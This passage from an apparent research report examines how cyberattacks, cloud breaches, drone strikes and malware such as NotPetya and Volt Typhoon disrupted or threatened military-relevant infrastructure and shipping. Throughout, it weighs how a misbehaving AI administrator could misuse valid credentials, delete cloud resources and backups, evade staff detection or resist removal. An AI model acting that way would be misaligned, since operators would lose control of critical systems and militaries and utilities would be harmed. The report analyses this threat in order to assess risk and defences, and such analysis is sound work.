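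The choice of targets is the main evidence that Volt Typhoon was not simply spying. A spy has little use for a water company's controls, and CISA considered the pattern inconsistent with traditional espionage. The targets' locations also support this. US intelligence has described a likely scenario in which China attacks infrastructure on Guam and disrupts communications across the Pacific, according to Security Boulevard's *China's Salt Typhoon Attacks Guam entity; US Sanctions Chinese Company* (2025). Lumen found that Hawaii, California and Texas were the most frequent targets. Hawaii and Guam are stronger evidence than California and Texas, because they are small and full of military bases, while the two most populous states would rank high on almost any list of American victims.

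The intrusions could also have been meant for espionage or coercion. CISA cited industry reports that the group stole passwords but not other data, yet at Littleton it sought operating documents, and Horka told Zetter that it had taken files on military operations. Horka thinks the hackers are both spying and preparing for disruption. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, told Congress that the purpose would be "societal chaos", which would put more pressure on American voters and politicians than on the Navy. Coercion of this kind would fit Littleton better than a plan to delay ships in the Pacific.

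China denies involvement and has claimed that Volt Typhoon is a CIA asset. A guilty government would deny it too, so the denial is weak evidence. The case for Chinese responsibility rests partly on evidence that governments have not published, and Zetter complains that for years officials called the group highly sophisticated but gave little evidence for it. Microsoft, Dragos and Lumen have each observed the group through their own customers or networks, which strengthens the case, though all three sell security and Lumen worked with the US authorities.

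The lack of any confirmed disruption also doesn't show whether the hackers were spying or preparing for war, since either group would leave the power on in peacetime. On balance, preparation to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis seems the best explanation of the targets. The most likely crisis is one over Taiwan, though that judgement is based more on Chinese strategy than on evidence from the networks.

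### What would be the same if the actor were an AI system

Software with the hackers' passwords could have followed their route from an office network to control equipment. An AI system that administered a utility's network would already have valid credentials, so it would not need to break in. Volt Typhoon was hard to spot because the hackers used valid credentials and built-in tools, which such a system would use every day in its normal work. Staff would have to notice that a legitimate administrator was doing the wrong things.

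An intruder could reach the files containing Littleton's procedures and grid data, and an AI assistant with access to the same files could read them in minutes. Lumen found that Volt Typhoon repeatedly targeted management platforms, which companies use to control many other machines, sometimes including their customers'. These platforms are also natural places to install an AI administrator.

The Volt Typhoon intrusions are only a partial guide to how quickly a utility would detect an AI system out of control. The intruders kept their access to one network for ten months while disrupting nothing. If an AI system began opening breakers, staff would notice at once that something was wrong. They might still take a long time to find the cause, and until they did, they could not be sure which accounts to close.

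Volt Typhoon seems to have chosen victims for their military value, and it can time an attack for when a base most needs power. A malfunctioning AI system would fail wherever a utility had installed it and at no chosen time, so most such failures would probably not affect the bases that matter most. An AI system pursuing its own goals might choose targets and timing more carefully, but the Volt Typhoon case is not evidence that one would. The group also had the patience and money of a state-backed team, and it had a replacement ready when the FBI took down the routers. Nothing in the case shows that a runaway AI system could rebuild its access in the same way.

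State direction can also make an attack less likely, because a state, unlike a software fault, can be deterred. Beijing has reasons not to black out an American base in peacetime, starting with possible US retaliation.

Human hackers may also use AI to do more of this work. US officials believe that an AI-powered framework called ARTEX played a part in recent intrusions at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture, as Bosch reported in *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (2026). That would still be an attack rather than a loss of control. Living off the land has so far required skilled people to type commands by hand. If AI does this instead, small utilities could face more intruders like Volt Typhoon, with no more staff to look for them.

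## What happens to armed forces when commercial clouds fail or are breached?

The US armed forces now keep pay records, spare-parts data, munitions counts and some air-defence software on clouds owned by four companies. In 2026 hackers got into a military platform built on those clouds, and Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Nobody has shown publicly that either event stopped a military operation, though much about both remains secret. A cloud concentrates even more control than the management platforms Volt Typhoon targeted, because one set of permissions can switch off more than a hundred applications.

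### How the Pentagon buys its cloud

In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract worth up to $9 billion (Demarest, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor*, 2022). An earlier plan, JEDI, would have given the work to one company. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 after Amazon challenged the award to Microsoft in court.

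The $9 billion is a ceiling, and each part of the military places its own orders under it. The Navy's cloud office ordered from all four companies in June 2026, according to *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders* (Smith, 2026).

The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, was already planning a successor to the joint cloud contract in 2024, according to Albon (2024), *DISA eyes more vendors, faster contracts for joint cloud successor*. The agency asked for offers in September 2026, with a ceiling of $21.6 billion over ten years, Edwards reports in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (2026). It wants to go beyond the four big providers, according to Wakeman (2026), *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle*. But the core contract is open only to American "hyperscale" companies, which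 have very large networks of data centres, and few outside the four are likely to qualify. Smaller firms may have to sell through the third-party marketplace that the contract also asks for.

The new contract covers everything from public web pages to top-secret intelligence. The Pentagon sorts most of this by "impact level".

| Level | What it holds | Where it usually runs |
|---|---|---|
| Impact Level 2 | Public and other low-risk information | The provider's ordinary commercial regions |
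| Impact Level 4 | Controlled but unclassified information, such as personnel records | Government regions, or walled-off parts of commercial ones |
| Impact Level 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including some that missions depend on | Regions or hardware reserved for government customers |
| Impact Level 6 | Information classified up to secret | Closed regions on the military's secret network |
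| Top secret | The most sensitive intelligence and plans | Closed regions with no connection to the internet |

The levels reflect the harm that would follow if someone read or altered the data. The Pentagon leaves availability to individual contracts, so a high level does not guarantee that the service will stay up.

### What government regions share with the commercial service

Amazon and Microsoft run separate government regions in the United States, with their own data centres and restrictions on who may work on them. Google relies more on software to isolate government work inside its ordinary data centres. In either case, the military rents a version of a commercial product that has some of the same weaknesses.

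Attackers can breach a cloud through its identity system, which checks who is signing in. In 2023 Chinese hackers obtained a key that Microsoft had created for consumer accounts and used it to forge sign-ins to State Department mailboxes, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board (2024). In a separate breach, hackers read Microsoft's corporate email and found credentials that customers had shared with the company. Fortune (2024) reports that one set let them into a test environment at the Department of Veterans Affairs for one second.

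Cloud providers' staff are another vulnerability that customers share. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that engineers in China were helping to maintain Pentagon systems on Microsoft's cloud. American "escorts" supervised them but often lacked the skill to judge what they were doing. Microsoft said within days that it had ended the practice, and the issue led to internal reviews and policy changes, according to the trade outlet Security Report.

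When a provider's commercial and government services share software, a flaw in the code can exist in both, and a faulty update can reach both, although closed regions usually get updates later. But sharing software also lets the provider fix a flaw for everyone at once. When hackers attacked Microsoft's SharePoint document software in July 2025, they hit servers that organisations ran for themselves. Microsoft said the cloud version was unaffected, and the Air Force had moved to that version in 2022, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Investigating Privacy Compromise on SharePoint Sites*.

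### The control plane

A cloud has two layers. The data plane does the work customers pay for, such as storing maintenance records or calculating salaries. The control plane manages which resources exist and who may use them. An administrator or a program sends it a request to start a machine, open a network connection, create an account or delete a backup. The control plane checks that the sender has permission before carrying out the request.

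A cloud outage can disrupt the launch of new machines without stopping those already running. In November 2026, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) had trouble starting new machines in one part of its Tokyo region for nearly six hours. Machines already running carried on, according to the log that AWS (2026) published, but they could lose their connection if customers changed their network settings, so AWS advised against such changes. For the first three hours, the readings that show whether machines are healthy were also missing or late. A military headquarters with a steady workload would hardly have noticed the outage, but one that needed more computing in a crisis would have had to add it elsewhere.

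In Tokyo the control plane was slow to carry out customers' commands, but it is worse if it carries out an attacker's. A hacker who breaks into a spare-parts application gets only the spare-parts records, while one who takes over the control plane can copy those records, create an account in the munitions application hosted alongside it, turn off the logs, and delete both applications and their backups.

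Deletion on that scale has happened by accident. In 2024 Google's cloud deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, because a Google employee had left one field blank when setting them up a year earlier. UniSuper kept copies in two locations, but both belonged to the same subscription and were deleted together. The fund recovered over about a week from backups, some of which were stored with another provider.

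An AI system that administered a military cloud account would need only ordinary permissions to do the same. Control-plane access is therefore the main thing to look for when judging authority, the second of the four links. Customers can limit it by splitting permissions between several administrators, requiring a second person to approve deletions, and keeping backups that no account can erase before a set date.

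### The Cloud One breach

The US Air Force started Cloud One in 2017 to bring its applications onto one platform, which uses computing from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. The platform added its 150th application in 2024, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *Cloud One expands in midst of Great Power Competition*. One application combines air-defence radar and other data from across North America, and another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations.

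On 27 November 2026 Reuters reported that hackers had breached the US Air Force's Cloud One platform. The report, which ran in The Straits Times as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), draws on five anonymous people. Three described the breach, and two of them said staff had discovered it within the previous month or so while upgrading the system. Only one said the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane. That person compared the control plane to a universal remote, which in theory would let intruders check the status of aircraft or follow the movement of spare parts. Reuters could not establish whether the hackers had done so, who they were or whether they had taken any data.

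A day later, the Associated Press cited an anonymous person familiar with the incident in ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026). The person said that the intrusion happened in early 2026, that it was a minor nuisance affecting no classified or mission-critical system, and that the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had dealt with the threat.

If both reports are right, the hackers went unnoticed for perhaps seven to ten months, about as long as the Volt Typhoon hackers did in Littleton. Cloud One's leaders had written in 2023 that they had a "100% success rate" in keeping attackers out, which may only have meant that they had not detected any.

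The reassurance is hard to weigh because it comes from one unnamed person. It could well be true even if the hackers held the control plane, since intruders do not always use the access they have. Rees (2026) points out in *Air Force Cloud One Breach* that no one has reported a breach of the four providers' own clouds, so the hackers may have reached only the layer the Air Force built on top. Even if no classified system was affected, the breach could matter, because much of the information an air force needs to operate, including records of spare parts, pay and maintenance schedules, is unclassified. Taylar Rajic of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told DefenseScoop that adversaries could find such data valuable (*Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach*, 2026). Rajic also asked how well the Air Force protects its classified systems if hackers could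 reach the unclassified ones so easily, but that concern has less support because the classified regions run on separate networks.

The known damage came after the discovery, when the Air Force paused the transfer of more applications to Cloud One and some users lost their administrator rights. Personnel also could not update applications already on the platform, just as companies were disclosing a new batch of serious software flaws. Much of this damage seems to have come from defenders locking the system down. That seems to fit Gruetzemacher's warning that containment can itself cut off a service, although no report mentions a cancelled flight or a late delivery of munitions.

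By 4 December nobody had publicly named the hackers, and the Air Force was still declining to discuss the platform's status. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force chief software officer, told DefenseScoop that the service should detect intrusions like this one "in minutes, let alone days". Chaillan has criticised the Air Force since resigning in 2021, but the long delay supports his complaint. The Pentagon has set a 2027 deadline for "zero trust", a design that checks every request instead of trusting anyone already inside the network. Experts quoted in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) say the requirements for zero trust keep changing, so an organisation never finishes implementing it.

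Accounts differ on which contractor was running Cloud One when the hackers got in. Reuters wrote that Leidos replaced SAIC in 2025, but a Leidos spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the company took over in May, apparently of 2026. If the spokesperson is right, the hackers got in while SAIC was running Cloud One and stayed through the handover to Leidos.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

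Amazon divides each cloud region into at least three availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network. A customer with copies in two zones should therefore survive the loss of one. In early March 2026, after a US-Israeli attack on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that two of the three Emirati zones and one Bahraini zone failed, disrupting about 60 services. Water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

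The redundancy failed because it depends on zones failing separately. If each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail in the same month is about 3 in 10,000. That calculation doesn't apply when an enemy targets the company, because the failures are no longer independent. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's zones lie within 100 kilometres of each other so that data can pass between them quickly. Being so close also puts them within reach of the same wave of drones. Fences and guards keep out intruders on foot, but they don't stop drones.

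In April a second zone failed in Bahrain and the whole region went offline. On 15 September Amazon said it could not recover data kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones, Markovic reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. But some government agencies, banks and hospitals had to wait because they were legally required to keep their data inside the country, according to Christian's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026).

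Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility for the strikes on Amazon's data centers and said it had attacked the company for supporting the US military, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Iran's Fars news agency said that the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the site's role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Kahn (2026) writes in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that Amazon would not comment on the claim.

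Whether the strikes hurt the US military is unknown. American forces run some of their work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude, an AI model they use for some intelligence tasks. But Amazon's US government regions are in the United States, so the Gulf sites probably held little sensitive American military data. The damage could have affected bases indirectly, since several large Emirati banks and payment companies had outages that could have delayed payments to the bases' local suppliers. No public account documents such an effect.

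### When Microsoft cut off an Israeli unit

A provider can also withdraw a military service on purpose. In August 2025 The Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's signals-intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, many of them held in the Netherlands. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without reading the unit's data. On 25 September its president announced that the company had found evidence for parts of the report and had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

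The effect on the unit seems to have been small. An unnamed Israeli official said the army's operational capabilities were unharmed, and The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first story. The unit also had seven weeks' warning before Microsoft acted.

This was a refusal rather than a loss of control, but it shows that a provider can remotely switch off selected services for one military customer. Software with the same permissions could do so too, probably without warning. Governments can try to prevent refusals by contract. Israel's separate cloud deal with Google and Amazon, called Nimbus, reportedly bars the two companies from denying service to particular government bodies. Such a clause binds managers, but it would not help if they had lost control of the system that cut the service.

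### Ukraine moved its data abroad

Ukraine's experience is the best argument for relying on commercial clouds. Ukrainian law required most government data to stay on servers inside the country until parliament changed it on 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) reports that early in the war a Russian cruise missile hit a government data centre and malware designed to erase files attacked the government's own servers. Ministries copied their data to commercial data centres elsewhere in Europe. Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices into Ukraine and says it had moved about 10 million gigabytes by the end of the year. Microsoft credits the dispersal with keeping civil and military operations going.

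Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud services and gave Ukraine much of this service free, so their accounts are partly advertising. Still, after the missile strike, it is hard to argue that the data would have been safer in Kyiv. Kahn reports a belief that Iran's strikes in the Gulf were the first deliberate air attacks on data centres in a conflict. If Microsoft is right about Ukraine, that can be true only of commercial data centres.

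The cloud seems to have protected Ukraine's data better than that of Amazon's Gulf customers, mostly because of where the data was stored. Russia could not bomb Ukraine's data in the European Union without attacking a NATO member or a neutral state, whereas the Gulf customers had rented space inside the war zone. Ukraine had also changed its law in time to move data abroad, while some Gulf customers were still legally barred from doing so. But storing data abroad makes a force dependent on working cables. Kahn counts 17 submarine cables through the Red Sea, where ships are exposed to missile attack.

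Storing data far away gives much less protection against a failure of control. An administrator, a hacker or an AI system with the right permissions can delete a copy in Dublin as easily as one in Kyiv. A national data centre is also vulnerable, because its operators may use the same management software and have fewer people to monitor it. The SharePoint attacks suggest they may also be slower to fix flaws.

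### Using several providers

The obvious remedy is to use more than one cloud provider. Christian describes a firm that runs its main systems on Amazon in the Middle East and keeps emergency copies with Microsoft or Google in Europe. That arrangement would have helped against the drones, and a backup with a second provider did help UniSuper.

But a military that rents from four cloud companies may still keep only one copy of each application. Suppose that each provider is down 0.1 percent of the time and that their outages are independent. An application with a full copy on each of two providers is then down about one-millionth of the time, if the switch between them works. An application that needs parts from all four is down about 0.4 percent of the time, which is worse than using one. Reports on Cloud One do not give the number of its applications that have a second copy elsewhere.

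Using more providers also gives attackers more ways in. If each of four providers had a 2 percent chance of being breached in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be nearly 8 percent. Rajic told DefenseScoop that the risks "cascade" when the Air Force depends on several vendors. But a breach at one provider doesn't necessarily expose what the others hold, unless the same accounts give access to all of them.

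Cloud One's weak point seems to have been the layer that joined its providers together. If an intruder or a faulty AI administrator controls that layer, a second provider is no fallback. A copy survives only if different people, with different passwords, control it. That separation costs money and makes the system harder to run, and a common platform is meant to avoid both problems.

According to Edwards, the Pentagon's next cloud contract includes devices that can keep computing at the edge of the battlefield with a poor connection or none, so a unit might carry on for a while without its cloud. But the contract also calls for central management that applies security policies and creates accounts automatically, and anyone who controlled that system would have a reach well beyond the Air Force.

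## How much does military shipping depend on civilian carriers, and what did NotPetya do to one?

In a major war, commercial shipping lines would carry nearly all the dry supplies that US forces receive by sea, but probably a much smaller share of the tanks and trucks sent first. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware disabled the computers of one such line, the Danish company Maersk, for almost two weeks. Maersk kept much of its cargo moving by managing shipments manually, and its customers could still book with other lines. If several carriers failed at once, customers would have few alternatives, and automation is making it harder for carriers to operate manually.

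### From Fort Stewart to a German quay

More than 85 percent of US combat power is in the continental United States, General Randall Reed told the Senate (*Statement of General Randall Reed*, 2026). Reed heads US Transportation Command (TRANSCOM), which organises the armed forces' transport. Troops mostly fly to a war, but nearly 90 percent of Army and Marine Corps equipment would go by ship, according to Defense News' *The US military ran the largest stress test of its sealift fleet* (2019).

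Suppose a tank brigade leaves Fort Stewart for Germany. Soldiers chain the tanks to the military's own heavy flatcars, which must be retired by 2035 and are becoming too weak for the newest vehicles. CSX, a commercial railroad, owns the main line past the base, and its crews and dispatchers move the train. The train arrives at a terminal in Jacksonville owned by the public port authority. The ship may belong to a commercial line, such as American Roll-On Roll-Off Carrier, or to the government, in which case a company runs it under contract.

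The ship may unload at Bremerhaven, a port the US Army has often used. The city-state of Bremen owns the quay there, and BLG, a logistics company majority-owned by Bremen, runs the vehicle terminal. Along the whole route, the US military owns only the tanks, the flatcars and perhaps the ship.

A failure at any of these steps could hold up the brigade, though not every delay would. RAND's *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness* found that the military requires its ships to arrive sooner than the rest of the delivery system can support. If the trains are late anyway, a ship that loses a day to a computer fault may not delay the brigade any further.

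Other countries also rely on private ships. Britain's main sealift vessels are four roll-on/roll-off ships, which vehicles can drive onto. A private company, Foreland Shipping, owns and crews them under a long-term contract.

### What carriers promise in advance

The United States pays carriers in peacetime so that it can call on them in a war. The Maritime Security Program gives operators of American-flagged merchant ships a yearly payment towards the extra cost of sailing under that flag. The Maritime Administration's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2027* list 60 ships in the program: 35 container ships, 20 roll-on/roll-off ships and five heavy-lift ships. Funding for 2026 was $390 million, about $6.5 million a ship. Six of the container ships have their own cranes, so they could unload at a pier whose cranes were not working.

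Operators in the program commit their ships through the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA), which other American-flag lines can also join. Members get preference for the military's peacetime cargo. With the secretary of defense's approval, TRANSCOM's commander can activate the agreement in three stages, each calling on more capacity. Operators also have to make their terminals, logistics services and crews available, so the military would also rely on the computers that run those terminals and services.

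The Civil Reserve Air Fleet works in much the same way for airlines. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors* describes its three stages. The first is for regional crises, and TRANSCOM used it in the 1990–91 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The second is for a major war in one region, and TRANSCOM used it in the Gulf War too. The third is for full national mobilisation and had never been used when the committee reported in 2014.

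| Programme | Size | Share of wartime lift |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime Security Program | 60 cargo ships | Provides most of VISA's capacity |
| Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement | Member lines' ships, terminals and inland transport | Nearly 20% of dry-cargo capacity for moving forces, and over 95% for supplying them by sea |
| Voluntary Tanker Agreement | 18 tankers | No public figure in Reed's statement |
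| Civil Reserve Air Fleet | 253 aircraft from 29 carriers | Over 90% of passengers and a third of bulk air cargo, on 2014 figures |

The two VISA percentages, which come from Reed, suggest that a failure among commercial lines would hurt resupply more than the initial deployment. The brigade's tanks would probably sail on government ships, but its food and spare parts would follow on commercial ones. If a carrier failed in the first week, the tanks might not be delayed at all, but the brigade might be short of parts a month later.

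The programmes also depend on the carriers staying in business. Carmel (2026), the head of the Maritime Administration, told Congress that declining cargo and competing priorities with the government's reserve fleet threaten the Maritime Security Program. The agreements oblige a carrier to provide its ships, but if its booking system fails, neither the agreements nor requisitioning the ships would get it working again.

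### The government's own fleet

In September 2019 TRANSCOM ordered a large part of the government's sealift fleet to get ready for sea at short notice. Only 40.7 percent of the fleet's 61 ships, or about 25, were fully ready to support a major operation, Defense News reports. Even that figure may overstate readiness, since getting a ship ready for sea does not show that it can load tanks and cross an ocean. RAND argues that such activations do not reflect what ships and crews would need to do on a real mission.

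A separate audit by the DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Navy's Military Sealift Command had misreported the readiness of 15 of its ships in routine reports.

Newer public figures mostly cover the number and age of the ships, and Reed's 2026 statement does not include how many could sail on time. FreightWaves' *Pentagon wants to buy 10 cargo ships to bolster aging logistics fleet* gives a median age of 47 years for the 46 roll-on/roll-off ships then in the Ready Reserve Force, the government's main reserve of cargo ships. Some still ran on steam. By the end of March 2026 the force had 38 roll-on/roll-off ships, according to the Maritime Administration's *National Defense Reserve Fleet Inventory* (2026).

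The Navy had planned to extend the lives of 31 old ships and buy about 26 used ones. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found that by February 2025 the Navy had extended the lives of six and bought seven. Officials told the auditors that extending a ship's life is increasingly expensive and usually does not make it more ready. Reed reports that 14 ships retire in fiscal 2025 and 2026, and 11 more between 2027 and 2031. Ships taken over from the Army have filled much of the gap so far, but Reed calls that relief "short lived".

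The reserve fleet is also a weaker fallback for commercial shipping than it looks, because companies run it. The Maritime Administration's *President Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Commits $6.2 Billion to Manage* announces 20 contracts to manage 51 of the reserve ships. Reed adds that government and commercial ships draw on the same limited pool of civilian sailors. A failure that kept crews on stranded commercial ships could therefore leave the reserve short of sailors.

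### How NotPetya reached Maersk

Companies in Ukraine use an accounting program called M.E.Doc to file their taxes. In 2017 hackers broke into the company that makes it and hid malware in the program's updates. The US and British governments later blamed the Russian military. On 27 June the malware, NotPetya, began to spread from computers that had installed the updates.

NotPetya spread without human direction. On each computer it collected any administrators' passwords left in memory and used them to sign in to other machines. It also used a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency to break into Windows computers that lacked a recent security fix. Then it scrambled the disk and displayed a ransom demand, although paying could not recover the data.

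Maersk was then the world's largest container line. In a 2018 reconstruction of the attack for Wired, the journalist Andy Greenberg traced the infection to a single computer in the company's Odesa office, where staff had installed M.E.Doc. From there it spread across Maersk's worldwide network within hours. To contain the malware, Maersk shut down systems at its container line, its port operator APM Terminals and its freight forwarder Damco, according to iTnews' *Maersk's NotPetya losses could hit $378 million* (2017). These shutdowns therefore caused some of the disruption.

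Fortune (2017) cites a Dutch broadcaster's report that the attack hit 17 of APM's terminals, including two in Rotterdam. Fortune's *Ransomware Attacks Halts Shipping Giant Maersk in Its Tracks* (2017) reports that the next day Maersk still could not take new orders and containers were backing up at terminals in the United States, India, Spain and the Netherlands. SiliconANGLE's *Shipping giant Maesrk says NotPetya attack cost it up to $300M* reports that none of Maersk's ships stopped. But Greenberg found that terminals had lost the files listing what was in the containers on arriving ships, so a ship could reach the pier without anyone ashore knowing which container to unload first.

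### The copy in Ghana

Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but not of the directory that lists every user and machine and controls who may sign in. It kept copies of the directory on about 150 servers around the world that constantly updated one another, so staff had treated each as a backup for the rest. Greenberg writes that NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the malware arrived.

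The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so an employee flew to Nigeria with the disk and handed it to a colleague, who took it to England. Maersk's 150 copies, like UniSuper's two, protected it against separate failures but not against a single failure that could reach them all.

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days. The company's interim report gives 9 July as the end of the recovery, 12 days after the attack. Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* puts the cost at $250 million to $300 million, most of it at the container line in the third quarter. That is about one percent of the year's $30.9 billion revenue. The line still carried 3 percent more cargo in 2017 than in 2016.

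Stix and colleagues would classify damage on this scale as only a "deviation" if they considered cost alone, but 12 days is long enough for a brigade to miss its ship.

Maersk also supports American sealift through its US subsidiary, Maersk Line, Limited, which runs American-flagged ships in the Maritime Security Program. No public account shows that NotPetya delayed any military cargo. This is only weak reassurance, because the armed forces rarely publish such delays and the United States was not moving an army overseas in June 2017.

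### Why Maersk kept going

Snabe, Maersk's chairman, said that volumes fell by only 20 percent during the recovery and that staff handled the remaining 80 percent by hand. According to Greenberg, they took bookings through personal email accounts and WhatsApp. Snabe had an interest in presenting the recovery as a success, but the annual volume figures make his account plausible.

Maersk could work by hand partly because much of the industry still did. In the annual report, Snabe complains that the processes behind container shipping "remain largely manual, paper-based". Moving one container could involve up to 30 parties and 200 exchanges of information. Maersk wanted to automate as much of this as possible. Automation makes sense for a shipping company, but a clerk who has never filled in a paper manifest will be slower to start working by hand in an emergency.

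Shippers who could not book with Maersk could book with a competitor, and some of the missing 20 percent presumably moved that way. The military, too, could cope more easily with losing one line if the others had spare capacity.

NotPetya is in one respect a closer parallel to loss of control of AI than the Volt Typhoon intrusions are, because it spread on its own and its makers apparently could not call it back. On the first day, the Russian oil company Rosneft also reported a major attack on its servers. If NotPetya was responsible and the Russian military had released it, the malware hit a company its makers probably did not want to hit.

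But NotPetya could not adapt or hide from the people removing it. Once Maersk had reinstalled a computer's software and fixed the Windows flaw, the computer stayed clean. Recovery from an AI system that resisted removal would probably take longer than Maersk's ten days, and even that recovery depended on the lucky power cut in Ghana.

### What TRANSCOM did not hear about

TRANSCOM can plan around a carrier's failure only if it knows about the failure. In April 2013 the Senate Armed Services Committee began examining what the command knew about break-ins at its contractors. The committee counted about 50 successful intrusions or other cyber events in the year to the end of May 2013. In at least 20 of them, hackers the committee linked to the Chinese government got into a contractor's network. TRANSCOM knew of two of those 20, or only one according to the introduction to the committee's report.

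The victims included airlines and shipping companies. In 2012 the Chinese military got into several systems aboard a commercial ship working under contract for TRANSCOM. It had earlier stolen flight details and passwords from an airline in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. The cases described involved stolen data and unauthorized access to networks, but no cancelled voyages.

Most of the problem was that information about intrusions did not reach TRANSCOM. Its contracts required companies to report some incidents, and only those on networks that held military data at the time. More than 80 companies had agreed to the clause, and by August 2013 they had sent two reports. The FBI had identified about half of the 20 intrusions, but TRANSCOM did not give the FBI a list of contractors until January 2014.

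The figure of 20 is also a minimum. When the committee questioned 11 contractors in detail, eight knew of no intrusions during the first half of 2013, while the other three reported 32 between them. The eight may have had better defences, but some may have failed to notice intrusions.

TRANSCOM responded by moving to require contractors to report any suspected breach, according to Defense One's *After hacks, Transcom to require contractors to report data breaches* (2014). Gillis's *Hackers enter systems of TRANSCOM contract carriers* describes a Senate provision that would require the Pentagon to designate "operationally critical contractors" and tighten their duty to report. By July 2015, TRANSCOM's commander and the general nominated to succeed him were telling the committee that security had improved significantly, according to FCW's *Transportation Command upbeat in cyber progress report*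 (2015).

They may have been right, but one of them ran the command they were describing and the other hoped to run it. Later audits related to sealift mostly examine ships, and there seems to have been no comparable public count of intrusions at carriers since. The rules that require carriers to report intrusions also might not apply if a carrier lost control of its own AI scheduling system, because no outsider would have broken in.

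### If several carriers fail together

Suppose six shipping lines each carry a sixth of the military's supplies, and each has room for a fifth more than its usual load. If one line stops, the other five can carry everything. If two stop, the remaining four can carry only 80 percent, and each further failure reduces that by another 20 percentage points.

So Maersk's recovery in 2017 is weak evidence of what would happen if several lines failed in the same week. Commercial customers would also compete for the remaining space, although VISA gives the military a claim on its members' ships. The government reserve could take some cargo, but it consists mainly of roll-on/roll-off ships, which would be needed to carry tanks.

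Several carriers could fail at the same time because they use the same software. NotPetya also crippled TNT Express, a European parcel company owned by FedEx. FedEx estimated its losses at about $400 million. Maersk and TNT both used Windows and had offices in Ukraine, but otherwise had little in common. If several shipping lines relied on the same AI system to assign cargo to ships, a single bad update could disrupt all of them.

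The military is building a shared system of its own, the Joint Transportation Management System, which is meant to combine the Pentagon's transport and payment records for more than 100,000 users by fiscal 2030. Reed says the team behind it has found ways to cut manual tasks by 95 percent. The system could help TRANSCOM notice sooner that a carrier had stopped and move cargo to another. It could also leave few people who know how to book a ship by phone when the system fails.

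Supplies already at sea or stored overseas would sustain a force for a time. An Atlantic crossing takes a week or more, so troops in Europe would not immediately feel a ten-day stoppage in American ports. They would feel it sooner if they were using ammunition and parts faster than planners had expected, which Reed warns would happen in a war against a capable opponent.

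## Can contractors disable or alter weapons and satellite links after delivery?

A contractor can cut off a satellite link within minutes, because the link is a service the company supplies continuously. Nobody has produced public evidence of a comparable off switch in a fighter aircraft, but an aircraft gradually becomes less useful without its makers' parts and software. If a company lost control of its own systems, a satellite network could therefore stop working before anyone reacted. An air force would usually have time to notice that its updates had stopped, or to refuse one it distrusted.

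### What the F-35 gets from its makers

Sustainment software manages a weapon's maintenance, parts, mission data and updates after delivery. The best-documented example serves the F-35, a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds with engines from Pratt & Whitney. The original system is ALIS (Autonomic Logistics Information System), and its replacement is ODIN (Operational Data Integrated Network). The change may be smaller than "replacement" suggests, since the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, treats ODIN as a new name for ALIS.

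A press report reposted on the forum DefenceTalk describes three tiers of ALIS servers. When a mechanic replaces a part, the squadron's server records the work and sends the record to a national server, which passes it to a single global server. The programme uses the global server to order spare parts and look for patterns in failures.

Ground crews also use the system to load mission data files, which describe an enemy's radars and air defences. The aircraft compares the signals it picks up with these files and works out a route that makes it hard to detect. After the flight, crews download the sensor recordings, which specialists can use to improve the next version of the files. If an enemy deploys a new radar and no update follows, the aircraft can still fly but its pilot is in more danger.

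A US Air Force unit, not a contractor, prepares the F-35's mission data files for most foreign buyers. The buyers pay for the work, but American policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States, according to TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*. A wrong entry in the files could direct a pilot towards a missile battery.

### How long can it fly disconnected?

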